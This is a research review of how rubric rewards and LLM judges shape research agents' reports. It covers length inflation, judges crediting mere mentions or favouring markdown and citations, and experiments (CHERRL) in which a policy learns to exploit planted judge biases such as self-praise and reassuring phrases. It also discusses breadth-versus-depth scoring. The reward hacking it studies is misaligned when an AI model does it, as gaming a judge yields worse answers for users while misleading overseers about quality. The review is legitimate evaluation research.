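Many research agents first learn by imitating examples from a stronger model, and if those examples are long, the agent will write at length even before reinforcement learning begins. Such imitation can't explain the growth that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because they applied reinforcement learning directly to an existing model and compared the result with the original.

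A teacher could still have had an indirect influence. RubricHub generates its criteria automatically from reference answers. If those answers were long and detailed, the rubrics would list more points and meeting them would take more text, so the reward would favor longer answers even though the policy never saw the references. But imitating good examples does not seem to do the same damage as optimizing for the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model that imitated RubricHub's example answers, with no reinforcement learning, scored higher than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria.

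Imitation matters more for full-report agents. Before reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu on thousands of worked examples from GPT-5 and an existing system for answering scientific questions. The examples for long-form questions averaged between about 2,700 and 5,400 words, depending on the source, counting the teacher's reasoning and searches as well as the final answer. Some of the length of DR Tulu's reports may therefore come from imitating these examples, and comparing the finished agent with the base model would mix the effects of imitation and reward.

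### Length curves from agents that write longer texts

Few published studies appear to measure how length changes while an agent trains on full reports. Research plans are a partial substitute, since they are closer to reports than medical answers are. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write such plans, and in early experiments the plans grew much longer. The paper's explanation is that a longer plan is likely to address more criteria and that model judges tend to favour long text. In response, the researchers strictly limited the length of the final plan, so their later results can't show how much longer the plans would have become.

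Shao and colleagues published a curve of DR Tulu's output length over about 4,000 training steps. Output became shorter at first, then slowly longer, then shorter again. They suggest that it first shrank because the model dropped unsuccessful habits left over from imitation, and shrank again because the model learned to stay within limits on output and searches.

This curve is weak evidence about padding in either direction. It counts everything in the agent's working record, including the text that search tools returned, so a change in the number of searches could move it even if the reports stayed the same length. The agent also ran out of search credits several times, which shortened the output for reasons unrelated to the reward. DR Tulu's training also differed from a plain coverage reward. It added criteria against faults as they appeared and rewarded good citations for part of the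 run, and its version of the GRPO loss weighted every token equally instead of dividing by each answer's length.

DR Tulu's scores suggest that coverage can rise without adding much irrelevant material. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised its rubric score from 81.4 to 92.4. Answer precision, which measures how much of the answer is relevant to the question, rose from 91.0 to 98.8, whereas relevance fell in the medical answers of Mahmoud and colleagues. But a report can be entirely relevant and still repeat itself, so high precision does not rule out length inflation.

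The finished agent's answers had an average length of 1,889 on that benchmark, compared with 6,445 for OpenAI's research agent. Shao and colleagues do not state the unit, which is probably words. They also do not report this figure for the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the reward made DR Tulu's reports longer or shorter.

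## The view that judges are at fault for crediting mentions and formatting

On this view, the rubric is sound but the judge applies it too generously, so the remedy is a better judge. A rubric may require a report to explain why a bridge collapsed, but if the judge gives the mark to any report that mentions the collapse, training will not favour the reports that explain it. A judge may also mistake tidy headings and tables for good content.

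Even a perfect judge could reward padding if the rubric is incomplete, so isolating judge error requires changing the judge while keeping the rubric the same. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for medical and science answers of a few thousand characters. In each field, they ran training once with a weak judge and once with a strong one.

### How much of the new credit is false

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test questions and found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three evaluation judges reject:

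*exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)*

If answers gain ten equally weighted criteria and the three judges unanimously reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two of the three judges reject doesn't count as false, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Model size made little difference. When trained with the weak judge on the medical questions, versions of the policy with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

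The high starting figures are less surprising than they look. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 of every 100 criteria and wrongly denied credit for about 7. Those answers met roughly 29 of every 100 criteria, so the judge would have given about 32 credits, nearly a third of them false.

The rise during training may have occurred because the policy learned to write text that the judge wrongly credits, or because its real improvements ran out, leaving false credit as a larger share of any new credit. Both probably happened. The medical model's score from the three evaluation judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the weak-judge model similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, whereas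 the strong-judge model finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

The flat rate under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because steady noise in the judging would also produce one. Borderline criteria would keep gaining and losing credit whether or not the policy had learned to exploit anything. The evaluation judges are also not clearly better than the strong judge. On macro-F1, which measures agreement with human experts' marks (100 is perfect), they scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge about 75. Some of the strong judge's "false" credit may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders.

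### What the judge gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types. The table illustrates each type with an invented passage from a report on whether a city should buy electric buses.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | Passage that wrongly earns the mark |
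|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | States that electric buses cost more to buy and less to run | "Electric buses cost more to buy than diesel ones." |
| Inferring unstated content | 34.6% | Explains that heating the cabin in winter shortens a bus's range | "Cities with cold winters may need more buses." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that electric buses have lower lifetime emissions than diesel ones | "Emissions are an important consideration for any city." |

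In the last example, the passage shares only a topic with the criterion. Such matches made up 21.1% of the cases of false credit. In another 16.6%, the answer made the required claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. These two errors come closest to accepting a mention as an explanation, and together they account for about 38% of the cases.

Matching on topic alone is especially damaging to a coverage reward. Criteria that require a specific assertion carry the most weight in these rubrics, but a judge that checks only the topic will credit any report that mentions it. A policy can then earn marks by mentioning every subject the rubric might include.

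The mix of errors barely changed during training and was similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. This suggests that the strong judge has the same weaknesses, but they cause errors less often.

Some generous marks are due to the grading instructions and the wording of the criteria, not to the judge. Under the instructions, the judge had to withhold the mark if any part of a criterion was missing, except when the parts were in a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". An answer that named only one method could therefore meet a criterion that listed three ways to save electricity after "such as". If the criterion was meant to require all three, the judge would reward thin coverage by following its instructions.

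### Longer answers under the weaker judge

Answers also grew more with the weak judge than with the strong one, in both medicine and science. In science, they grew to 2.4 times their original length with the weak judge and 1.6 times with the strong one. The strong judge reduced the added length by about 42% in medicine and 57% in science.

This is the most direct evidence that judge error makes answers longer, because the runs in each field differed only in the judge. But each setting had only one run, so chance could account for part of the difference. The 2,000-token limit could also have hidden some of the difference, since medical answers under the weak judge probably grew long enough to reach that limit. The comparison also can't show whether the weak judge favoured length itself or credited more of the mentions that longer answers contain.

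### Padding and real completeness

A judge may be right to prefer longer answers if they contain more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether judges favor length or content, using two sets of paired short answers. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded one answer without adding new facts, typically from about 64 words to 178. Another 25 pairs matched a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors only length would choose the longer text in both sets, while one that favors content would choose it only in the second.

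The table also includes a formatting test of 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. Each figure for padding and markdown is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded or markdown version minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no overall preference.

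| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose the complete answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could usually recognise a complete answer, but three of them also favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 marked padding down slightly, but its score of −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Some of the additions may not be padding, since a 64-word answer can be terse enough that a reader welcomes elaboration.

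Telling the judges to reason step by step did not remove the preference. GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.06. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

These judges compared two whole answers rather than marking one criterion at a time. The RubricAtlas experiments, which used full financial reports and detailed requirements, found no detectable gain from adding irrelevant or repeated text. A preference for padding in whole-answer comparisons therefore doesn't show that a judge with a good rubric will reward padding in a report.

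### Headings, tables and citations

Four of Soumik's five judges preferred markdown to plain prose by a wide margin, and for every judge except Llama this preference was stronger than any preference for padding. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so the position of the answers can't explain the result. Reasoning step by step reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49.

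The look of a citation can have a similar effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) took pairs of equivalent answers to questions from HotpotQA, a set of short factual questions that each draw on more than one document, and added citation-like text to one answer in each pair. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude and 47.2% for DeepSeek. Full citations and bare source labels had the strongest effects, which suggests that the judges responded more to signs of authority than to extra words. In another test, where the worse answer had citations, GPT-5.5 chose it in 50.5% of cases, and instructions against favouring citations reduced this to zero.

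Language models may also give extra weight to tables. *Format as a Prior* (2025) presented the same facts in several structured forms and found that tables influenced models more than knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) or infoboxes (summary panels) did. The study tested how models weigh source material, though, and they might treat tables differently when judging a finished report.

None of these experiments changed only the formatting of a full research report, so their effect sizes may not apply to such reports. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested a minimal change, a single bullet mark in front of an answer, and cautions that the measured preference depends on the length of the text after the bullet. One heading could matter much less in a 7,000-word report than in a 100-word answer, but the report's whole layout could matter more.

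The closest evidence from full reports comes from judges' mistakes. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the best of several reports on the same question without a rubric. Rubric scores checked by doctoral-level annotators determined the correct choices. The researchers examined 52 wrong choices by three judges and attributed four (7.7%) to a bias towards structure or length. A language model that sorted all the judges' errors put the share at 5.5%.

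In one of these mistakes, DeepSeek-V3 compared two reports on a technical protocol. The better report was 6.2 kilobytes and cited the official specification. The other was four times as long and relied on a single blog for its performance figures. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer one and gave its diagrams, code samples, clearer headings and performance figures as reasons. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewarded a report for its precise-sounding figures, even though the report had no references and the judge had noted that its sources might not be real.

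The 7.7% figure probably understates the bias towards length, because Liu and colleagues chose reports within about 10% of one another in length, not counting web addresses. (The pair above seems to be an exception, unless web addresses made up most of the longer file.) The share of errors involving structure or breadth also varied widely between datasets, from about 19% on a Chinese-language set to under 2% on an English scientific one.

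Even so, formatting was far from the main cause of error. In 63.5% of the mistakes, the judge relied on qualities that the rubric did not measure. One question was about training small models by reinforcement learning or by distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). All three judges preferred a report with recent sources and concrete test results, while the rubric gave more weight to explaining why distillation works better. A rubric would at least direct the judge's attention to that explanation, so these errors are better evidence about judges that have no rubric than about the judges in a coverage reward.

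### What a policy does with a biased judge

A judge's bias affects training only if the policy discovers it. Ordinary training runs make this hard to observe, because a judge can have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by planting biases themselves. In their training environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against its rubric and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as particular words. The reward is:

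*reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus*

The bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers record the bonus and the rubric score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without improving its rubric score.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on two sets of tasks that call for short answers. These were VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench. Each run had one planted bias. The table shows the training step at which the model began exploiting the bias, and how often the untrained model could produce the feature when asked.

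| Feature that earned the bonus | Start on VerInstruct | Start on HealthBench | Produced on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 | 100% |
| Warm or reassuring phrases | Never | 68 | 98.7% |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 | 95.0% |
| A three-part layout | 301 | Never | 66.0% |

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early in training, so learning to write better answers initially worked against self-praise. Reassuring phrases appeared about equally often in good and poor HealthBench answers, and the policy exploited them within 68 steps.

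The three-part layout spread slowly even after the policy had discovered it. In the other five successful cases, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the layout, since the small model often failed to produce it even when asked.

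Training with the layout bonus made the model worse at following instructions, the task it was being trained for. It scored 27.3 on IFBench, a separate test of instruction-following, compared with 31.7 before any training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias.

CHERRL shows that a policy can adopt a format simply because the judge rewards it, but not how often this happens with ordinary judges. Its fixed bonus of 0.5 is a large and unusually reliable incentive. However, ordinary headings and bullet points should be easier to produce than an exact three-part structure, and they probably appear in many good answers already. If a judge favoured them, a policy might quickly learn to exploit that bias, although CHERRL did not test this.

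### Whether formatting helps the reader

Judges' apparent bias toward formatting may be partly good judgment. Someone reading a 20-page report needs headings to find what they need, and a table can make a comparison of five products much easier to follow than a paragraph. Research benchmarks also treat presentation as part of quality. One of the two question sets behind DeepResearch RewardBench scores readability, including clear structure, alongside comprehensiveness, insight and instruction-following.

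Soumik's results partly support this defence. The judges' preference for markdown was generally strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference score was +1.00 for mathematics and +0.25 for creative writing, while Claude Sonnet 4's scores were +1.00 and 0.00. A judge that favoured markdown regardless of the task would be less likely to show this difference.

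Soumik also had two annotators choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five judges. This is a weak test because one annotator was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, close to what random choices would give. The answers were also short, so headings were of little use. Readers of a long report might well want formatting more often.

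The defence of crediting formatting is more convincing for navigation than for depth. Headings help readers find nine subtopics, but they do not explain any of them or show how they relate. They can make the missing connections harder to notice, because a writer can start a new section under a heading without explaining how it follows from the last. A judge can reasonably reward a clear layout under a readability criterion, but it is wrong to let the layout raise its mark for analysis.

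### How far a better judge helps

In the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed about six-sevenths of the false credit. A strong judge costs substantially more to run, and they suggest a cheaper safeguard for training with a weak one. At intervals, they had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the evaluation judges' score. The weak judge's reward did not show when to stop training.

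Judging full reports is likely to be harder. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared language models' judgments of long texts, including two sets of research reports, with those of human experts. For pairs of reports on the same question, they counted how often the model and the experts agreed on which was better or that the two were tied. On 200 Chinese reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the experts from 47% to 71%. On 640 reports in Chinese and English, it raised agreement from 36% to only 44%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on the second set but reached only 57% with a rubric. These figures are not directly comparable with the strong judge's 92% agreement on medical and science criteria, because ranking whole reports is a different task from marking single criteria. However, they suggest that a judge that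 works well on short answers may be much less reliable on reports.

Better judging also solves only part of the problem. When judges rated the short answers without a rubric, the overall rating for medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (These ratings appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone.) The strong judge thus reduced the decline by about 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Its remaining errors may explain some of the rest. But it already agreed with human experts about as well as the evaluation judges did, and those judges still preferred the untrained model's answers when they had no rubric.

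## Whether wide coverage costs depth

Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, the total cannot show whether a report is wide or deep, because it leaves out how the criteria are related.

Suppose a rubric for a report on electric buses covers nine subjects, each with a chain of three linked facts. In one chain, cold weather shortens a bus's range, so each route needs more buses, which raises the cost of the service. One report states only the first fact in each chain. Another states all three facts for three subjects and ignores the other six. Both reports meet 9 of the 27 criteria, so each scores 33.3% if all criteria count equally.

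### How DRBench Pro scores breadth and depth

*DRBench Pro*, published in October 2026, uses the links between criteria to score breadth and depth separately. Its researchers started from 48 Wikipedia articles, two from each of 24 domains, and followed links outward for up to three steps to build trees of related subjects. From these trees they made 144 cases, each with ten branches, and 44,102 criteria, about 306 per case. To meet a criterion, a report must state how two linked subjects are related. The agents saw only a research question written to avoid naming the subjects in the tree.

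In a case on roguelike video games, one chain requires the report to state that the 1980 game Rogue gave the genre its name, that characters in Rogue die permanently, and that players got around this by copying their save files.

The judge's mark for each link is 1 if the report fully meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A link at the end of a chain has a breadth and a depth equal to its mark. For every other link, the formulas are:

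*breadth = 0.6 × the link's own mark + 0.4 × average breadth of the links below it*

*depth = 0.25 × the link's own mark + 0.75 × c × weighted average depth of the links below it*

The factor c is 1 if the report covers the link itself and 0.75 if it does not, so a gap in a chain reduces the credit for whatever comes after it. The weighted average sorts the links below from deepest to shallowest and gives each one half the weight of the one before.

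The report's breadth is the unweighted average of its branch scores. Its depth combines those scores with the same halving weights, so the best branches count most. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth).

Applied to the two bus reports, the formulas give very different scores:

| Report | Flat count | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens all nine chains | 33.3% | 60.0% | 25.0% | 38.7% |
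| Completes three chains | 33.3% | 33.3% | 87.7% | 54.1% |

In the wide report, every branch has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25. In the focused report, three branches score 1 on both measures and six score 0. The three complete branches have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, out of a total of about 2 for all nine, so the focused report's depth is 87.7%.

The geometric mean lowers the score of a lopsided report. A report with 20% breadth and 80% depth gets 40% overall, while one with 50% on each gets 50%. An ordinary average would give both 50%.

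### Agents that cover more also tend to go deeper

The researchers tested 16 agents in July and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 came first on every measure. Below it, the rankings for breadth and depth often differed, as these six agents show:

| Agent | Overall | Breadth (rank) | Depth (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04% | 53.09% (1) | 61.91% (1) |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98% | 49.06% (2) | 53.69% (5) |
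| o3 Deep Research | 49.45% | 45.77% (4) | 54.32% (2) |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06% | 40.00% (11) | 54.08% (3) |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.34% | 44.61% (5) | 47.09% (10) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 35.16% | 29.33% (16) | 43.37% (13) |

Claude Opus 5's lead may come partly from how the benchmark was built, because an earlier Claude model selected the links and wrote the questions and criteria. When the researchers rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, Claude Opus 5 still came first among the four agents compared, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6.

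The contrast between breadth and depth was sharpest on a question about the career of the British entertainment mogul Lew Grade. Grok 4.5 scored 54.48% for breadth and 29.82% for depth, while Perplexity's agent scored 27.33% for breadth and 55.19% for depth. Their overall scores were nearly the same, at 40.31% and 38.83%.

Across the 16 agents, those with higher breadth scores also tend to have higher depth scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.76, although a single case like this can suggest a trade-off. Some correlation is expected because both scores come from the same marks, and a more capable agent will probably do better on both. The result therefore doesn't rule out a trade-off for a particular agent with limited space or time, but it is evidence against the idea that wide reports are generally shallow.

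Breadth and depth scores also rose together in comparisons that kept the model the same. The researchers ran Qwen3.8 Max with its own web search and in their framework, which splits each question into three parts and searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Breadth was 15.5 points higher in the framework, and depth was 6.3 points higher.

They also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 cases in both this framework and LangChain's open-source Open Deep Research. The LangChain system made about 134 searches per question instead of 10 and wrote much longer reports, which scored 6.5 points higher on breadth and 16.8 points higher on depth. The search tools and the workflow changed together in both comparisons, so the cause of the gains is unclear, but neither comparison shows breadth growing at the expense of depth.

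### Distant facts are the first to go

A trade-off may appear when an agent decides what to leave out. For seven models in the Wikipedia framework, the researchers compared each model's retrieved material with its final report. Overall, the reports did not fully meet 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met.

Reports left out more of the retrieved facts the further those facts were from the starting subject. Averaged over the seven models, reports kept about 78% of the retrieved facts one link away, 50% two links away and 31% three links away.

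Models differed in whether their reports lost more breadth or more depth relative to the material they retrieved. DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports had 90% of that material's breadth score and 81% of its depth score, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's had 80% of the breadth score and 92% of the depth score.

Dropping facts distant from the question is often good editing. Someone who asks about the origins of roguelike games may not need to know that players copied their save files. The figures show that writing a report tends to shorten chains of facts, but they don't show that including the missing facts would have improved the report.

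### What the depth score leaves out

*DRBench Pro* defines depth as coverage along a chain of linked facts. This is different from good analysis, because a report could state every fact in a chain without weighing any evidence or drawing a conclusion. A single sentence in parentheses was enough for o3 Deep Research to meet the criterion about copying save files. The question also asked why the defining features of roguelikes persisted as computers changed, but none of the twelve sample criteria published with that report tests the report's explanation.

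The formula doesn't always require the connecting step either. Suppose a bus report states that cold weather shortens a bus's range and that extra buses raise costs, but not that a shorter range means more buses. It gets a depth of 67%. A report that includes the connecting step but omits the rise in costs gets only 44%. In the benchmark's own trees, where each link usually leads to five others, the equivalent scores are nearly the same (36% and 35%).

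The weighting also favours each report's best chains. With ten branches, the best one gets half the weight in the depth score and the best three get about 88%, while the breadth score gives each branch a tenth of the weight. A report that covered two branches completely and ignored the other eight would score 20% for breadth and 75% for depth.

All 16 agents scored higher for depth than for breadth, but uneven coverage can produce the same result, so the scores don't prove that their reports were deep.

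Expert ratings give the depth score some support. Three experts rated each of 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. The depth score had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with their depth ratings. The overall score correlated at 0.83 with their overall quality ratings, compared with 0.60 for a flat count, so the tree adds useful information.

However, the researchers compared the depth score only with the experts' depth ratings. If experts rated good reports highly on everything, the score could match those ratings without measuring depth in particular. Comparing the score with the breadth ratings as well would help test this.

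### Measures of analysis

DEER, the December 2025 benchmark whose scores barely correlated with length, comes closer to measuring analysis. Han and colleagues don't total its coverage and quality items separately in their main results, but they do report scores by dimension.

The five deep research systems scored between 7.05 and 7.51 out of 10 for format and style, but only between 4.74 and 5.56 for analytical soundness. They scored even lower, between 4.22 and 4.79, for fulfilling the request. Within that dimension, scores for scope were particularly low because the reports often lacked an explanation of what they would cover, what they would leave out and why.

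Adding web search appears to have weakened the analysis. The table compares the same reasoning models with and without it:

| Model | Soundness without search | Soundness with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.21 | 6.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 | 4.44 |

Han and colleagues suggest that bringing in varied outside material can blur the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that gathering more material can harm a report, although search also greatly improved the scores for factual support. It doesn't isolate the effect of wider coverage, since a search can change a report's content without adding subjects. The fall for GPT-5.2 is also small, and GPT-5.2 itself gave these scores.

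In a different set of scores, systems with broader coverage also tended to score higher on analysis. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a judge score reports from 12 systems, one of them in two language versions. The judge scored comprehensiveness separately from depth, which Liu and colleagues describe as deep analysis of causes, impacts and trends. The two scores ranked the systems in almost the same order.

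Every system scored lower for depth than for comprehensiveness, by about 2 to 7 points. These scores compare each report with a reference report by Gemini's research agent, and a score of 50 means the two are equal. The gap therefore means that the systems compared less favourably with Gemini on depth than on comprehensiveness, not that their reports were shallow in absolute terms. The two rankings may also match closely partly because the judge's general impression of each report affected both scores.

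### Questions that need more reasoning

In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues classified the depth of their 101 prompts by how many dependent steps an answer needs. Nineteen prompts needed one step, 46 needed two or three, and 36 needed four or more. An example of the hardest kind asks for an investment strategy based on current economic indicators and tested against at least two historical scenarios, with contingency plans.

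Scores fell steadily as the number of steps increased. Sharma and colleagues describe the drops as sharp, but the figures that *DRBench Pro* quotes from their study are milder. Without half marks, the scores were:

| System | All prompts | Four or more steps | Widest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 61.5% | 59.6% | 56.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 59.7% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 48.7% | 47.5% | 50.8% |

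The hardest prompts make up over a third of the benchmark and lower the overall average. Even compared with the remaining prompts alone, they score only about 2 to 3.5 points lower.

The widest prompts, which draw on more than five sources or on clearly separate fields, were even harder for Gemini and OpenAI. There were only 13 such prompts, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result. The decline in performance as reasoning steps increase is evidence that agents struggle with longer arguments, but it comes from comparing different prompts, so it cannot show that covering more makes an agent reason less well.

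Criteria about unstated requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of failures, though that share depends partly on how many such criteria the rubrics contain. Synthesis criteria check whether a report connects information across sources instead of just listing it. Failures on unstated requirements are harder to classify as problems of coverage or depth, because the report may be missing either a subject or analysis.

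### How often reports fail for lack of depth

Zhang and colleagues also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts refined them. Four of the types bear on breadth, depth and padding:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Lack of analytical depth | 11.09% |
| Redundant content | 2.51% |
| Poor organisation, including missing connections | 2.26% |
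| Limited analytical scope | 0.90% |

Shallow analysis was about 12 times as common as narrow scope. One shallow report assessed the commercial prospects of electric power technologies. The task required a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates uncertainty by running a model many times with random inputs. The report mentioned the method but gave no probability distributions, sampling process or confidence intervals. It also named PESTEL, a framework for studying political, economic and other outside influences, in a title but never applied it. A criterion that required only a mention of either method would have credited this report.

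Shallow analysis was not the most common failure, however. Invented but plausible content accounted for 18.95% of failures, and insufficient searching for 16.30%. Shallow analysis tended to occur alongside insufficient searching, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor retrieval causes it. The correlation doesn't prove this, but the explanation is reasonable. It suggests that some reports are shallow because the agent found too little, not because it covered too much.

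The 12-to-1 ratio is less certain than it looks. The researchers checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels against those of four experts on reports from two systems. Agreement was good, between 0.74 and 0.92 where 1 is perfect, but the check only distinguished between reasoning, retrieval and writing failures. Shallow analysis and narrow scope both count as reasoning failures, so the check doesn't show how reliably the model told them apart.

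There is less direct human evidence about shallow reports than these percentages suggest. *DRBench Pro* collected expert ratings of full reports, as did Han and colleagues, but both used them mainly to check automatic scores. An expert and an automatic judge can agree on which report is better even if neither report is deep enough to be useful.

### Whether coverage training makes reports shallower

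None of these studies shows that training on a coverage reward reduces depth. They compare finished agents, some of which may have been trained on coverage rewards, but they don't compare versions of the same agent trained with and without one. The evidence that reports are often shallow is reasonably good, but the cause could be something else, such as weak reasoning or too little searching.

The closest training evidence comes from the short medical answers discussed earlier, where coverage scores rose while the model made worse decisions for the patient. But making a bad decision is different from analyzing a question shallowly, and answers of a few thousand characters have little room for the long arguments a report might need.

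The effect on depth probably depends on what the criteria require. A rubric that mostly names separate subjects favours breadth, as in the earlier ten-criterion example. But about 80% of the criteria in *DRBench Pro* are three links from the starting subject, so an agent trained on an unweighted count of them would earn most of its reward from distant details. It might then fill its reports with obscure facts without improving the analysis.

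A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one rewarded for an unweighted count of points covered and the other for well-developed arguments, and hold report length equal. Experts could then rate the analysis without knowing which reward produced each report.

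## Whether higher scores survive when length is held equal

When the higher-scoring of two reports is also the longer one, an evaluator has three main ways to check whether length explains the difference.

1. Set a common target length. Every agent gets the same instruction, such as to write 1,200 words, and the judge scores whatever comes back. Agents don't all comply, though, and fitting findings into a set space is a different skill from finding them.
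2. Compare only reports of similar length. The evaluator takes existing reports and drops any pair whose lengths differ by more than some margin, such as 10%. This leaves the reports unaltered but discards much of the data, and the remaining pairs may be unusual. An agent that normally writes 7,000 words will face a concise rival only on questions where it happened to write little.
3. Estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The evaluator measures how fast scores rise with length, then calculates *adjusted score = raw score − slope × (length − reference length)*. This keeps every report, but one slope has to suit every agent.

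Suppose, using invented numbers, that scores rise 1.5 points for every 1,000 words and that we adjust each score to a reference length of 4,000 words. A 7,000-word report that scores 68 loses 4.5 points and ends at 63.5. A 3,000-word report that scores 60 gains 1.5 and ends at 61.5. The gap falls from 8 points to 2.

Some of the 6 points that disappeared may have come from useful content. Suppose that, of every 1.5 points, 1 comes from facts the reader can use and 0.5 from marks the judge should not have given. An adjustment for the judge's mistakes alone would use a slope of 0.5, which puts the reports at 66.5 and 60.5, a gap of 6 points. Subtracting the whole slope therefore also removes 4 points that came from useful facts in the longer report.

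An evaluator might still want the full adjustment, because long reports take more time to read and should be useful enough to justify that time. But the adjusted score then includes a penalty for length, and it can't be used to measure how much of the length was padding.

### Seven models with a 1,200-word target

*DRBench Pro* tests full reports with a common target length. It reruns seven models in its Wikipedia framework on 24 cases, one from each domain, keeping the research settings the same and asking for 1,200 words.

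| Model | Words before | Words after | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.11% | 43.31% | −5.80 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.16% | 44.30% | −0.86 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | 45.13% | 41.94% | −3.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.20% | 38.19% | −5.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.86% | 38.07% | +1.21 |
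| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.82% | 33.41% | −2.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.09% | 34.01% | +1.92 |

Qwen3.8 Max's reports became 47% shorter, and their coverage score fell by 12%. Either much of the longer text had added little to the score, or the shorter reports covered most of the same points in fewer words. Some of the lost text may still have been useful, since the benchmark doesn't score explanation or facts outside its list.

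Among the other models, scores didn't consistently rise or fall with length. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost nearly as many points as Qwen3.8 Max after cutting only 15% of its text, and Qwen3.7 Plus wrote 32% more and scored lower. A target length probably changes what a model includes as well as how much it writes. With only 24 cases, changes of a point or two could also be chance.

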